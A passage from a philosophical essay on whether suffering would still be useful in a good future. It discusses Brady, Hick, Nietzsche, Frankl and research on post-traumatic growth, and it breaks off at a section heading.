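# Whether suffering is useful in a good future, and how the question differs for rich and for average people

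## What suffering is and what it means to call it useful

Suffering is an unpleasant experience that a person minds having. It ranges from mild distress to agony and includes grief, shame and loneliness as well as hunger, nausea and physical pain. Bain, Brady and Corns (2020) point out in *Philosophy of suffering* that even people lucky enough to avoid war, famine, poverty and oppression suffer a good deal. Philosophers and religious writers have long argued over whether suffering does people any good, and the argument has become more practical as doctors have learned to relieve more of it.

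Some people think a life without suffering would be shallow. A columnist in Christianity Today describes people who have resisted suffering that way, and Elephant Journal (2025), a popular magazine, calls life without pain dull. Others answer that only people who have escaped the worst suffering talk this way. The columnist's own examples are physical problems, job tensions and family crises, which gives that answer some support. So does the view of the novelist W. Somerset Maugham, who trained as a doctor in London and watched patients die there. Medical Independent's *Lifting the painted veil* quotes his verdict that suffering "did not ennoble; it degraded".

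Taken literally, though, the answer is false. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who survived the Nazi concentration camps, wrote that human life cannot be complete without suffering and death (reprinted by Friends of Silence, 2022). He had certainly not escaped the worst, since Beliefnet's *The Good That Can Come from Suffering* (2000) describes him enduring more than three years of hunger, cold and brutal beatings. But other people who have suffered badly disagree with him. A cancer survivor, writing in Christianity Today's *When Bad Things Happen*, calls it a myth that sufferers automatically become better people, and reports that cancer made the writer neither better nor worse. Counting how many sufferers take each side will not settle the matter, partly because they often use the same word for different things.

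### Pain, unpleasantness and suffering

Pain, in its ordinary sense, is a sensation a person feels in some part of the body, usually where there is damage or a threat of damage. Unpleasantness is the quality of feeling bad, which pain shares with nausea, boredom and shame. Pain is normally unpleasant, but people with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report pain that does not bother them. Corns (2024), in *Pain and Suffering*, takes such cases as vivid evidence that pains do not always hurt.

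Suffering requires something more than unpleasantness, namely that the person minds it. The philosopher Michael Brady gives the most exact version of this idea. In the account that Brady (2022), in *Suffering as Experiential*, defends, there are three layers:

- a sensation;
- a desire that the sensation not be occurring, which makes the experience unpleasant;
- a further desire that this unpleasant experience not be occurring, which makes it suffering.

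The further desire has to be "occurrent", meaning active at that moment, so that it draws the person's attention or pushes them to act. A runner may find the burning in her legs unpleasant without giving it much thought. On Brady's account, she starts to suffer when she starts wanting it to stop.

One objection is that babies and animals cannot have desires about their own experiences. Brady replies that the desire need not be a thought the subject could put into words, and that even a one-year-old can mind an unpleasant noise.

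This definition is broad enough to include both boredom that leads someone to find a better job and dying of an untreated tumour. An argument that suffering is useful because of cases like the first doesn't show that cases like the second are useful too.

### Does suffering have to be felt?

People disagree about whether suffering is an experience. Kious (2025), in *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, distinguishes three uses of the word: unpleasant sensations, distress at a threat to something a person cares about, and a failure to flourish, whether or not the person notices. Tate, in *Objective Suffering*, says the debate in bioethics between subjective and objective accounts continues and has political and ethical consequences.

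The argument that suffering can go unfelt rests on examples. *Suffering and Intellectual Disability* reports several that Tate and a colleague, Robert Pearlman, have used: a child in an abusive relationship who knows nothing different, an addict who is eager to keep using drugs, and a billionaire whose greed leads him to neglect his family. Tate and Pearlman think all three are suffering, though they might deny it. The usual objection is that someone must then set a standard of flourishing for everyone, which leaves little room for people who live well in unusual ways.

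Jennifer Corns, a colleague of Brady's at Glasgow, defines suffering more precisely, as a significant disruption to agency. An agent, in her sense, is an individual distinct from its environment that can use its capacities to change that environment, according to norms that concern its own integrity. A human being is many agents at once, including a body that needs water, a parent, a friend, and an employee. Illness disrupts agency by damaging capacities, and drought disrupts it by changing the environment. Corns argues that either can happen without the person feeling anything unpleasant.

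Brady objects that agency can be disrupted without suffering, and that people can suffer with very little disruption to their agency. Falling in love disrupts a person's sleep, appetite and concentration, yet it is blissful. Someone who cries over a lost partner every night but has productive and sociable days is plainly suffering at night, although very little in his agency is disrupted. Corns can point out that people talk of suffering a financial loss or a defeat, which need not be feelings. But Brady observes in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering* (2025) that people also say a shoreline suffers erosion, and a shoreline has no agency to disrupt. Ordinary speech is too loose to decide between the two accounts. Brady's better argument, from his 2022 reply, is that the experience-based account offers a simple explanation of why suffering is bad. Pain is bad because it hurts,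 and no further explanation seems necessary.

From here on, "suffering" has the experience-based meaning, both because of Brady's arguments and because a definition shouldn't settle whether suffering is useful before someone has looked at the evidence. Corns accepts that on her account suffering is constant and inevitable, since nobody can satisfy all the norms of all their roles at once. That would make a future without suffering impossible almost by definition. Tate errs in the opposite direction. In a passage Brady quotes, he maintains that pain a child needs in order to grow up well is not suffering, which rules out useful suffering of that sort by definition.

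This choice leaves out some harm. On the experience-based meaning, the abused child who knows nothing different may not be suffering at a given moment. The child is still being harmed, so that harm has to be counted as something other than suffering. The terms "hardship" and "deprivation" help here. Hardship is difficulty, effort or lack that a person goes through, whether or not they suffer from it. Deprivation is a lack of food, health care, safety or income that a person cannot escape by choosing to.

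### Three ways to be valuable

When we call something useful, we normally mean that it has instrumental value, that is, value only because of what it brings about. A bus ticket is an example, since people want one only to get somewhere and a free lift would do just as well.

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. An evening with an old friend, for example, is worth having even if nothing comes of it. Hardly anyone thinks suffering in general has final value, although Brady argues that pain and remorse can be good in themselves when fitting responses to injury or wrongdoing.

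Constitutive value is the value a thing has as a necessary part of some good. For example, solving a crossword is an achievement partly because it is difficult. If the answers were already printed in the grid, there would be no achievement. Similarly, Errmann and Arango (2025) find that hardship can be an obstacle for consumers on the way to a purchase, but when people pay for an experience, the discomfort of harsh conditions is often part of the goal.

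Hardship can occur without suffering. A crossword has to be hard, but a solver who enjoys every minute achieves just as much as one who is miserable. Someone who claims that suffering has constitutive value therefore has to show that the good requires the unpleasant feeling as well as the effort. Grief is a more promising case. Brady argues that mildly unpleasant feelings are not enough when a loved one dies, and that grief is appropriate only if the mourner minds it considerably.

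### Pain as a warning

Physical pain is the clearest example of suffering that is useful for its effects. A few people are born unable to feel it (congenital insensitivity to pain). As children they bite their tongues and lips, burn their hands and walk on broken bones, because they feel no pain to make them stop. They can see blood, and adults can warn them about hot stoves, but this protects them far less than pain protects other children.

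Brady explains that pain directs attention to the damaged place and keeps it there, gives the person an insistent motive to get away from the cause, and makes the injured part tender so that they guard it while it heals. Seeing an injury, or believing one exists, has these effects less reliably. Brady also cites Paul Brand, who tried and failed to build a system that would alert people to bodily damage without any unpleasant feeling.

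This makes a strong case that human beings as they now are need some capacity for pain. But Brady compares pain with "feasible competitors", and what is feasible changes. Brand's failure is evidence about the devices he could build. The argument also covers only pain that still provides useful information. A patient who knows her hip is broken and is already lying still in a hospital bed learns nothing from another night of agony. Brady himself distinguishes chronic pain from useful pain. Insensitivity to pain is also a bodily condition, so it gives little guidance on whether people need loneliness or despair.

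### Useful now and worth keeping later

People often confuse the claim that suffering is sometimes useful now with the claim that a future able to remove suffering should keep some of it. The warning case shows that a person can accept the first claim and reject the second, since they can be grateful for pain today and still hope that engineers will replace it. In *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018), the psychologist Brock Bastian addresses the second claim by asking David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish all suffering, what it would mean to succeed completely in maximising pleasure and reducing pain.

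The second claim follows from the first only if we also assume that nothing better will come along. Suppose, for illustration, that avoiding an injury does 10 units of good and that the pain that prompts a person to avoid it does 4 units of harm. The pain is worth having, because the net gain is 6. Now suppose that someone invents a sensor that prevents the same injury just as reliably but does only 1 unit of harm. The net gain rises to 9, so anyone who keeps the pain instead gives up 3 units and gets nothing in return. The pain was valuable only as a means of preventing the injury, so it is no longer worth having once a less harmful means exists.

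A replacement for pain must provide all of the benefit that the pain provides, and the person must be able to get it. A sensor that only a rich hospital can supply does not replace pain for a farm worker who has no access to one. The same pain can therefore be useful or pointless, depending on whether the person can get a replacement.

Sometimes suffering has no useful function to replace, because it only accompanies the thing that does good. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* recalls that Charles Meigs, a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics, thought labour pains desirable and beneficial, and that in 1847 a New York medical journal recorded a belief that pain was vital to surgery. But patients under anaesthetic healed perfectly well, so the pain had not contributed to the cure. Brady makes a similar point in reply to Corns, who had suggested that hunger could be good, all things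 considered, for someone who is dangerously obese. Brady answers that the good comes from not eating, and that if a pill could take the hunger away, the person should take it.

Better technology cannot defeat a constitutive claim in this way. If difficulty is part of a good, any technology that removes the difficulty replaces that good with a different one. A helicopter can take a climber to the summit with less effort, but she will not have climbed the mountain. A constitutive claim can still be wrong, because the suffering may not be part of the good, or the good may not be worth the suffering.

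### Four questions, in order

These distinctions give an order in which to judge any claim that some suffering is useful:

1. Does the suffering cause the good? (For a constitutive claim: is it really a part of the good?)
2. Could something less bad replace it?
3. Who bears it, and with what choice?
4. Is the good worth the price?

Asking about cause and replacement first saves work, because both are largely matters of fact. If suffering doesn't cause the benefit, or something else could produce it, the inquiry can end before anyone has to weigh one person's agony against another person's growth.

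In *Is suffering inherently meaningful?*, a discussion on a philosophy forum, an anonymous contributor remembers people saying that AIDS had helped them find meaning in life. The contributor doubts this and thinks what probably helped was the fellowship of other patients, whom everyone else treated as outcasts. If so, the illness helped only by bringing the patients together, and people can find fellowship without a fatal disease. The contributor adds that the patients who had reached the end stage were not the ones expressing gratitude. This is one person's recollection and proves nothing about AIDS patients in general, but it shows that a claim about finding meaning in suffering can leave out what caused the benefit, whether something else could have provided it, and who suffered without benefiting.

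Whether suffering is worth its benefits depends first on who bears it, which matters especially when comparing rich and average lives. Comfortable people, who have secure food, health care and safety and can recover from setbacks, often choose their hardships and can stop them. Average people, near the middle of the world's population in income and health, are poor by rich-country standards though usually not starving, and more of their hardship is deprivation. Suffering that someone accepts for her own benefit may be unacceptable when she can't refuse it or when the benefit goes to somebody else.

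The harm of the suffering itself is the hardest of the four to judge, because people disagree about how much suffering matters in itself. Kious, a psychiatrist, thinks that emotional distress matters less than most people assume. He imagines two patients with identical heart attacks, one terrified and one calm, and only one treatment room. The terrified man is suffering more, but Kious holds that the doctor should toss a coin, because each man's claim to treatment comes from the threat to his life. On this view, distress mainly alerts people to other things that matter. If he is right, much of the harm that seems to come from grief comes from the loss, and would remain if the grief were taken away.

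Kious still gives suffering some weight. He agrees that it would be wrong to terrify a stranger with a hidden ultrasonic device, even if the fear did the stranger no other harm. His argument weighs emotions against life and limb, so it does not easily extend to months of untreated bodily pain, where the experience itself may be most of the harm.

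## The goods that suffering is said to bring

To check whether suffering causes some good, one has to know which good. Defenders of suffering have variously claimed that it brings strong character, great achievements, meaning, and virtues such as compassion and wisdom. They also disagree about whether suffering is a means to the good (instrumental) or a part of it (constitutive).

### Character formed through danger

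John Hick, a British philosopher of religion, believed in a loving and all-powerful God and had to explain why such a God would allow so much suffering. An explanation of this kind is a theodicy. Hick gave his in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), and it depends on three premises:

- God created people unfinished, so that they could become good through their own free choices.
- People can make serious moral choices only in a world that contains real danger, where their actions can do real harm.
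- Goodness that someone has achieved by facing danger and temptation is worth more than goodness that God hands over ready-made.

Hick called this process soul-making, a phrase he borrowed from the poet John Keats. To support the second premise, he imagined a world in which God steps in to prevent every injury. A climber who slipped would float to the ground, and a thief's victim would lose nothing. God would have to suspend the laws of nature whenever someone was in danger. Since nobody could harm or rescue anyone else, nobody would have any use for courage or kindness.

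In this argument, part of the value of people's courage lies in how they acquired it, so God could not have achieved the same good by creating people who were already brave. But the premises require danger and temptation, and neither is the same as suffering. A clerk who turns down a large bribe has shown some character, even if refusing it causes her no distress.

A great deal of suffering forms no character. A baby who dies of an infection in its first week has no time to become brave, and torture can destroy a character that someone has spent decades forming. The philosopher Michael Tooley argued that the world contains far more suffering than moral development could require. Another philosopher, D. Z. Phillips, denied that any later good could justify suffering like that of the Holocaust.

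Hick accepted that some suffering only damages people, and he appealed to mystery. He argued that nobody would feel compassion if everyone knew that suffering always did the sufferer good, so people can learn compassion only in a world where some suffering seems pointless. He also thought that people go on developing after death until all of them reach heaven, so the baby still has its development ahead of it.

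If the appeal to mystery is right, the baby suffers for the benefit of the people who watch. The theologian David Ray Griffin thought it immoral for God to inflict pain for his own ends in this way. Heaven may compensate the baby, but that does not show that the infection was necessary, and the appeal to heaven does not help anyone who doubts there is an afterlife.

The philosopher G. Stanley Kane asked why loving care could not form character as well as suffering does. Hick replied that someone who has mastered temptation has a more stable and responsible character than someone who was good from the start. This is partly a psychological claim, which evidence could support or undermine.

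Even if Hick is right about his imagined world, where harm is impossible, that world is very different from any that technology could produce. Vaccines and anaesthetics do not suspend the laws of nature. People who have both can still betray, neglect or rescue one another, so they still face serious moral choices. Hick's argument therefore does not count against a world with much less suffering than this one.

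### Greatness and the overcoming of resistance

Friedrich Nietzsche defended suffering without trying to justify God. In section 225 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he called the wish to abolish suffering crazy and said that the discipline of great suffering had produced every enhancement of humanity so far. He was attacking a morality he found in Arthur Schopenhauer, who held that an action has moral worth only if it comes from compassion. According to Janaway's *Nietzsche's perspectives on suffering* (2025), Nietzsche objected to its assumption that suffering is bad in itself and so always gives people a reason to remove it.

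On the simplest reading of section 225, great suffering is a means of producing great people and great works. Read this way, the claim is exaggerated, because talent, luck and good teachers have also contributed. It also leaves open whether something less bad could have produced the same results.

Bernard Reginster, in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), finds a constitutive claim in Nietzsche instead. His argument runs as follows:

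1. People want particular things, and they also want to overcome resistance in getting them. Reginster thinks this second desire is what Nietzsche meant by the will to power.
2. Nobody can want to overcome resistance without wanting there to be some resistance.
3. Suffering is the experience of resistance.
4. So a person who wants a great achievement wants suffering as a part of it.

The good, on this reading, is the overcoming itself, which is why a mountaineer would refuse a helicopter to the summit.

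Janaway disputes the third step. Someone working on a hard puzzle meets plenty of resistance but is more likely to be absorbed than to suffer. A pedestrian stopped by a red light may be briefly impatient, which hardly counts as suffering either. Reginster's definition even implies that a torturer suffers when his victim resists him.

Most of the suffering that people want to abolish is also unlike a mountaineer's. Schopenhauer supported his pessimism by pointing to hospitals, torture chambers, slave quarters and battlefields, where nobody chose an obstacle for the sake of overcoming it. Nietzsche had blinding headaches, and Janaway doubts that he wanted them for the challenge. If Reginster's argument covers only the difficulties of artists and climbers, Nietzsche has not answered the pessimists he was attacking.

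Patrick Hassan, another Nietzsche scholar, has developed Reginster's reading in a way that could answer this. He distinguishes two ways a part can help make a whole good. An enabling condition keeps its value wherever it occurs, so something bad can make a good whole possible and still be bad. A contributor's value depends on its surroundings. Janaway compares a contributor to a vivid yellow brushstroke, which improves a painting by van Gogh but would spoil Vermeer's *View of Delft*. If suffering is a contributor, it always feels bad, but whether it is bad to have in a life depends on the rest of that life.

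Hassan applies this model only to resistance a person meets in striving for a goal, but Janaway extends it to every kind of suffering. Nietzsche wrote in *The Gay Science* that his pain had made him deeper and led him to a new happiness. If this is true, then on this model his illness was a good part of his life, though it would have been a bad part if it had led to self-pity and the end of his career. Janaway accepts that the model also covers paralysis and sexual assault, provided they were necessary to some later growth, and he calls this "a challenging and potentially troubling view".

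The model offers very little guidance to anyone who has to act. A doctor has to decide on treatment when nobody can yet tell whether the illness will deepen the patient or ruin her. The model also applies only where the growth would not have happened without the suffering. Nietzsche's testimony cannot establish that, because he could not know what he would have written in good health.

### Would Nietzsche have agreed that suffering is bad?

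In *On What Matters* (2011), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that there are objective truths about what people have reason to want, and that people know some of these truths by intuition. One of his clearest examples was that suffering is bad in itself. Janaway explains in *Attitudes to suffering* that fundamental disagreement about such beliefs would threaten the claim that people know them by intuition. Nietzsche's view therefore mattered especially to Parfit, because if Nietzsche had thought hard about suffering and had the opposite intuition, it would be unclear why anyone should trust Parfit's.

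Parfit's answer was that people would mostly agree if they knew the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts and were free of distorting influences. He then tried to show that Nietzsche was no exception. He argued that Nietzsche was praising the effects of suffering when he wrote that profound suffering makes people noble, and that a thing with good effects can still be bad in itself. Parfit also thought that Nietzsche lacked the objective concept of a reason, and that with it he would not have denied that everyone has a reason to avoid suffering.

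Two Nietzsche scholars, both quoted in Persson's *Smärtans och lidandets intrinsikala dålighet* (2023), have rejected this conclusion. Janaway holds that growth through suffering is a recognised form of well-being, and that a course of events can be good as a whole with suffering as a necessary part. He concludes that for Nietzsche suffering is not bad in itself for the sufferer. Andrew Huddleston, who replied to Parfit in *Nietzsche and the hope of normative convergence* (2017), holds that suffering is intrinsically neither good nor bad.

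Persson answers that suffering could not play the role Huddleston gives it if it were neutral in itself. This seems right at least where the good is supposed to lie in overcoming something, because overcoming a thing that was never bad isn't impressive. Janaway's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise either, because a component can be indispensable to a good whole and still be bad. Hassan calls such a component an enabling condition.

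In his 2025 article, Janaway relies on a different distinction. He argues that suffering is "phenomenally" bad, meaning that it feels bad and people dislike it, but that this does not make it "normatively" bad, meaning that people have a reason not to want it. He admits that Nietzsche surely had a reason to look for remedies for his headaches. Yet that reason presumably came from how the headaches felt. Janaway can still say, as he does, that Nietzsche would never have let such reasons override everything else.

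Parfit's own argument also has a weakness, because nobody can test what Nietzsche would have believed under ideal conditions. If those conditions include sharing Parfit's concept of a reason, they may guarantee much of the agreement that Parfit hoped to find. Delon goes further in *Strangers to ourselves* and argues that the origins of people's attitudes to suffering give grounds for doubting those attitudes, and that looking inward at how suffering feels does not remove the doubt.

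For Parfit, suffering is always bad, so a life with the same growth and less suffering is always better in that respect. On the contributor model, suffering that belongs to a good whole may not be bad at all, and removing it could make the life worse. Neither view supports suffering that contributes to nothing good, so they disagree less in practice than this contrast suggests.

### Meaning in suffering that nobody can avoid

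In the last section of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche made a different claim, that humanity's curse was the meaninglessness of suffering rather than suffering itself. People will accept suffering, and even look for it, if someone shows them a purpose in it. But the purpose doesn't have to be real to help people bear suffering, and it can also make them suffer more. Nietzsche thought Christianity had done this by teaching people to see their misfortunes as punishment. As Janaway points out, he wrote about the resulting guilt with dismay.

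Viktor Frankl built a form of psychotherapy on the idea that people need meaning. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946), he described three ways of finding it: through work, through love, and through the attitude a person takes to unavoidable suffering. One of his patients was an elderly doctor who had been depressed since his wife's death two years earlier. Frankl asked what would have happened if the doctor had died first. The doctor said that his wife would have suffered terribly, and Frankl replied that the doctor had spared her this by surviving and mourning her.

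Frankl insisted that people do not need to suffer to find meaning, and that when suffering is avoidable, the meaningful thing to do is to remove its cause. He called unnecessary suffering masochistic rather than heroic.

Quotations from Frankl can easily leave out this condition. Friends of Silence reprinted his remark that life cannot be complete without suffering and death. That remark comes from his account of the camps, and the condition comes later, where he explains his therapy. Someone who reads only the remark could reasonably conclude that Frankl wanted people to keep some suffering in their lives.

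*I Desire to Suffer, Lord, because Thou didst Suffer*, an article on the sixteenth-century mystic Teresa of Avila, argues that Christian ascetics do more than manage suffering they cannot avoid. They may also seek suffering out, or defend avoidable suffering as good for the person who has it, and this can make social injustice seem normal. The article adds that people can make good use of unavoidable suffering without the suffering itself being good.

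Someone could object that even the meaning found in unavoidable suffering is only a comforting story. The doctor spared his wife by outliving her, and he would have spared her just as much if he had felt no grief. Frankl could answer that the doctor was going to grieve anyway and could choose only how to bear it. That is a good answer for a widower, but it gives no reason to keep suffering that people have learned to prevent.

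### Virtue, and suffering as a fitting response

Wright, Snow and Warren (2020), in *Suffering, Virtue, and Character*, call Michael Brady's *Suffering and Virtue* (2018) a landmark. The book, which is not a theodicy, takes from Nietzsche the idea that strong people seek out hardship to show their strength in overcoming it. In *Precis of Suffering and Virtue*, Brady (2021) accepts that much suffering has no value and that people should do what they can to relieve it, but he maintains that creatures like us cannot develop virtue or live a good life without suffering of some kind.

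Part of his case is constitutive. Stonestreet, in *Suffering and Virtue*, a review of the book, sets out the argument in steps that come to this:

1. A virtuous person responds correctly to circumstances.
2. Some circumstances are inevitably bad.
3. The correct response to bad circumstances is to suffer.
4. So a virtuous person will suffer.
5. Virtue is part of a good life, and therefore some suffering is too.

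Remorse, for example, feels bad, but someone who cheated a friend and felt none would be a worse person. Brady's explanation is that the feeling is bad but its relation to the wrongdoing is good, because remorse is a fitting response.

On Brady's definition, people suffer only if they want their unpleasant experience to stop. Coplan and Battaly (2021), in *Enough Suffering*, point out that conscientious people want to feel remorse when they have done wrong, so they seem not to suffer from it. Brady (2021), in *Response to Commentators on Suffering and Virtue*, replies that they want remorse that bothers them, because a faint regret that never did would not be serious enough. So they want the feeling to stop but also think it right that they should have it.

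The second step limits the argument much more, because it is a fact about the world as it is, and the argument covers only how people should respond to that fact. People should grieve when a friend dies, but nobody should die to give them something to grieve about. Stonestreet suspects that a world in which nobody needed compassion or charity might be better than ours, but that its inhabitants would not be recognisably human. Even if she is right about the inhabitants, that doesn't show that they would be worse off.

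### Does strength require suffering?

The other main part of Brady's case is instrumental. Worthwhile achievements take patience and courage, and nearly everyone eventually meets illness or disability, which call for humility, adaptability and creativity. Brady argues that people need to suffer to acquire these virtues, though he does not claim that suffering is enough.

Snow (2021), in *How Good is Suffering?*, replies that meaningless suffering tends to weaken people. In the film *Cool Hand Luke*, the commandant of a prison camp makes Luke dig a deep hole, fill it in and start again. The work has no purpose except to break him, and for a time it does. Snow finds less extreme versions of this in ordinary illness. Patients with an autoimmune disease may be unable to learn what will happen to them, and patients caught between hospitals and insurers may give up because the system seems arbitrary.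 These patients lack control, which Snow thinks people need to find meaning in what they go through. She concludes that only suffering the sufferer finds meaningful is necessary for strength.

Brady agrees that meaningless suffering is more likely to do damage, but says that some people find meaning in their suffering only later, after rethinking their lives, and become strong even though it seemed meaningless at the time. He adds Hick's suggestion that the greatest strength may need suffering that is undeserved and has no visible point.

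Brady's own word "despite" does not help his case, because if someone becomes strong despite her suffering, something else may have made her strong. Snow mentions rape survivors who help to run telephone helplines, and parents who campaigned after the school shooting at Sandy Hook. In her view, they recovered meaning by changing things for other people. Their suffering gave them a reason to act, but they may have benefited mostly from acting and from having others to act with. Wright and colleagues find a similar view in several other writers, who think the potential for growth lies in how people respond to suffering, not in the suffering itself.

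Snow also worries that, if suffering can build character, friends and doctors may think less of a patient who becomes bitter. Brady agrees that such blame would usually be unfair, and adds that anger at injustice or illness can be appropriate.

Coplan and Battaly deny that suffering is necessary at all. They draw on Aristotle's view of education, in which children learn to love what is good and hate what is bad mainly through games, poetry, music and physical exercise. The children will struggle and feel some discomfort, but they need not suffer. Brady finds this unrealistic, because children see other children being bullied and some lose a parent, and surely a well-brought-up child suffers then.

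Such a child no doubt suffers, but this shows only that suffering is hard to avoid in childhood. Brady needs to show that a child who escaped it would turn out less virtuous, which would require comparing children who have suffered more with similar children who have suffered less.

It is also unclear whether one person can acquire all these virtues. Snow thinks that perseverance hardens people while humility softens them, so a patient who is humble about her chances may find it harder to keep fighting. Brady answers that a patient can be humble about one thing and determined about another. She may accept that she will never be a great footballer and still be determined to live with her illness. Snow also allows for this, and suggests that different sufferers may need different virtues.

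### Compassion, wisdom and belonging

Brady thinks compassion requires two people to suffer. One has to be in trouble, and the one who helps has to feel pain at it, because merely believing that something is bad seldom moves people to act. In *Brady on Suffering and Virtue*, Miller (2021) asks why enjoyment is not necessary for vice if suffering is necessary for virtue. Drawing on the same idea, Brady tentatively answers that people are selfish enough to need no extra push towards vice, but often need one to make amends or face danger. If so, suffering is valuable here because human motivation is weak, and anything else that moved people to help just as reliably would do.

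Coplan and Battaly point out that compassion can harm people who are oppressed and already have too much to bear. Brady accepts this, and also grants that people in such conditions need less suffering to develop many of the virtues he describes.

In *Why Suffering Is Essential to Wisdom*, Brady (2019) cites the legends about the Buddha. In the best-known version, a prince grows up in a palace, sheltered from every hardship. He starts to search for wisdom only after he goes outside and sees an old man, a sick man and a corpse. The story supports the idea that a person who knows nothing of suffering will not be wise. But the prince was young and healthy, and he learned mostly from other people's misfortune.

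Coplan and Battaly suggest that curiosity, rather than suffering, could lead people to wisdom. Someone might examine her own behaviour for racism simply because she wants to know the truth. Brady replies that curiosity contains some frustration at not knowing, but he adds that perhaps his claim should cover only knowledge of what is bad. This is a large concession, because his claim would then not apply to most of what people study.

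He also makes a concession to Miller, who doubts that wisdom is a single virtue. Brady is happy to replace it with several traits, such as giving good advice, reflecting carefully and understanding oneself. He then needs a separate argument that suffering is essential to each trait, and curiosity or long experience might be enough for some of them.

Brady also claims that suffering holds groups together, because it shows others what someone values. Remorse under a just punishment can show that an offender accepts the rules. Sacrifice can show love, and a painful initiation can show commitment. One of his examples of a painful initiation is the rite of the Gisu, a people of eastern Uganda. Coplan and Battaly think the rite is close to torture and that praising it encourages an unhealthy ideal of manliness. Brady denies that enduring extreme pain is the highest form of courage, and mentions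 milder initiations, such as making new members of a sports team sing.

This reply rather undermines the original claim, because if singing badly in front of the team is enough to prove commitment, a group doesn't need severe pain to get it. Brady also admits that he overstated his case about love, and he now claims only that love requires a willingness to put the other person first at times. A couple can have that willingness for fifty years and rarely have to suffer for it.

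The table lists the goods and the link that each position needs. Brady appears three times because his arguments need different links.

| Position | Good it promises | Link it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hick | Character that a person has earned | Constitutive: real danger and temptation are part of what gives the character its value |
| Nietzsche, on the simplest reading | Great people and great works | Instrumental: great suffering produces them |
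| Nietzsche, as Reginster reads him | The overcoming of resistance | Constitutive: there is no overcoming without resistance, and resistance has to involve suffering |
| Nietzsche, as Hassan and Janaway read him | A life that is good as a whole | Constitutive: the suffering is a part that the good whole could not do without |
| Frankl | Meaning in spite of suffering | Neither: suffering is the occasion for a good attitude, and only when nobody can avoid it |
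| Brady, on fitting responses | Responding correctly to loss and wrongdoing | Constitutive: the painful feeling is part of the correct response |
| Brady, on personal virtues | Strength, humility, compassion and wisdom | Instrumental: people cannot develop these virtues without some suffering |
| Brady, on groups | Justice, love and trust | Mostly instrumental: suffering shows other people what someone values |

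## Checking whether suffering causes growth

People who credit suffering with their growth can't compare themselves with who they would have been without it, just as Nietzsche couldn't compare himself with a healthier Nietzsche. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tried to address this problem by studying large numbers of people who have lived through illness, bereavement, accidents or war. They use the term "post-traumatic growth" for the positive psychological change that people report after struggling with a severe event.

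To show that an event made people grow, researchers need to know what those people were like before and after it, and how much they would have changed without it. Most studies of post-traumatic growth begin after the event, so participants have to supply the rest from memory.

### How psychologists measure growth

The usual questionnaire is the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, which the American psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun published in 1996. Its 21 items cover five areas, which *Evaluation of a modified version of the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory-Short Form* lists as relating to others, new possibilities, personal strength, spiritual change and appreciation of life. One item is "My priorities in life have changed". In the version that *Posttraumatic Growth and Subjective Well-Being in Men and Women after Divorce* describes, people rate each item from 0 (they did not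 experience the change as a result of their crisis) to 5 (they experienced it to a very great degree), so the total runs from 0 to 105.

*Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) cites a review of studies in which 58 to 83 per cent of participants reported growth after severe events. If those people are right about themselves, such events improve most of the people who live through them.

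The inventory cannot record losses, which is one reason for caution. A woman whose friends drifted away during her illness has to answer 0 to an item about feeling closer to others, the same answer as a woman whose friendships didn't change. In *Testing the Validity of Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth in Young Adult Cancer Survivors*, Park and Sinnott (2018) gave 83 survivors the inventory and two questionnaires on which they could also report negative changes. The broader questionnaires appeared to detect more change.

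A more serious problem is how much each item demands. Mangelsdorf and colleagues draw on work by Eranda Jayawickreme and Laura Blackie, who pointed out that a person has to do several things to answer accurately. For an item about friendships, she has to:

1. judge how close her friendships are now;
2. remember how close they were before the event, which may be years ago;
3. work out the difference;
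4. decide how much of the difference came from the event, rather than from everything else that has happened since.

People are bad at judging how much they have changed, even when nothing terrible has happened. Richard Robins and colleagues (2005) asked students how much their personalities had changed during four years of college, and compared the answers with the change in their scores on standard personality tests. The average correlation was about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

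The errors also tend to exaggerate how much growth trauma causes. People generally believe they improve with age, and *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* suggests that they can easily credit this improvement to a trauma. A man who had a heart attack at 42 and thinks he is wiser at 45 than he was at 40 can easily credit the heart attack, but something else may have made him wiser, or he may be no wiser at all.

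Believing that one has grown can also be a way of coping. Andreas Maercker and Tanja Zoellner, who worked with former political prisoners, thought that some reported growth reflected active mastery of what had happened, and some came from reinterpreting the event and thinking better of oneself. The comfort people get from such a belief is a real benefit, but they can believe they have become kinder when they haven't.

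Mangelsdorf and Eid note in *What makes a thriver?* (2015) that people also report growing through positive experiences. Those experiences gave them nothing to cope with, so coping cannot be the whole explanation. Either good events really make people grow, or people tend to see growth after anything important. Both possibilities weaken the case that growth requires suffering.

### Measuring people before the event

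Frazier and colleagues (2009) checked the inventory in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* They gave American undergraduates ordinary questionnaires on the areas it covers, then repeated them two months later. In between, 122 of the students had been through a traumatic event. The researchers compared how much these students thought they had grown with how much their answers had changed.

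Believed growth and actual improvement were mostly unrelated. Students who believed they had grown tended to be more distressed than before the event, while students whose answers had improved tended to be less distressed. Belief in growth, unlike actual improvement, was also associated with a habit of looking for the good side of a bad situation. Frazier and colleagues concluded that the inventory does not appear to measure change from before to after a trauma.

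In this study, the students whose distress had risen were not the most likely to improve, though we would expect them to be if distress itself produced growth. This is only a correlation, and some students may have felt better because they had improved, but it fits better with the idea that people grow as their suffering eases.

Two months is a short time, though. Mangelsdorf and colleagues would not expect real growth within the first year after a major event, because people usually get worse before they get better. So the study is good evidence that people misjudge their own growth, but much weaker evidence about how they change in the long run.

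Measuring people before they suffer also helps to separate growth from recovery. Suppose a father's relationships score 70 out of 100. His child dies, he withdraws from everyone, and the score falls to 40. A year later it is 65. A researcher who first measured him after the funeral would record a gain of 25 points, but this is only recovery, because he is still 5 points below where he started.

### Bad events compared with good ones

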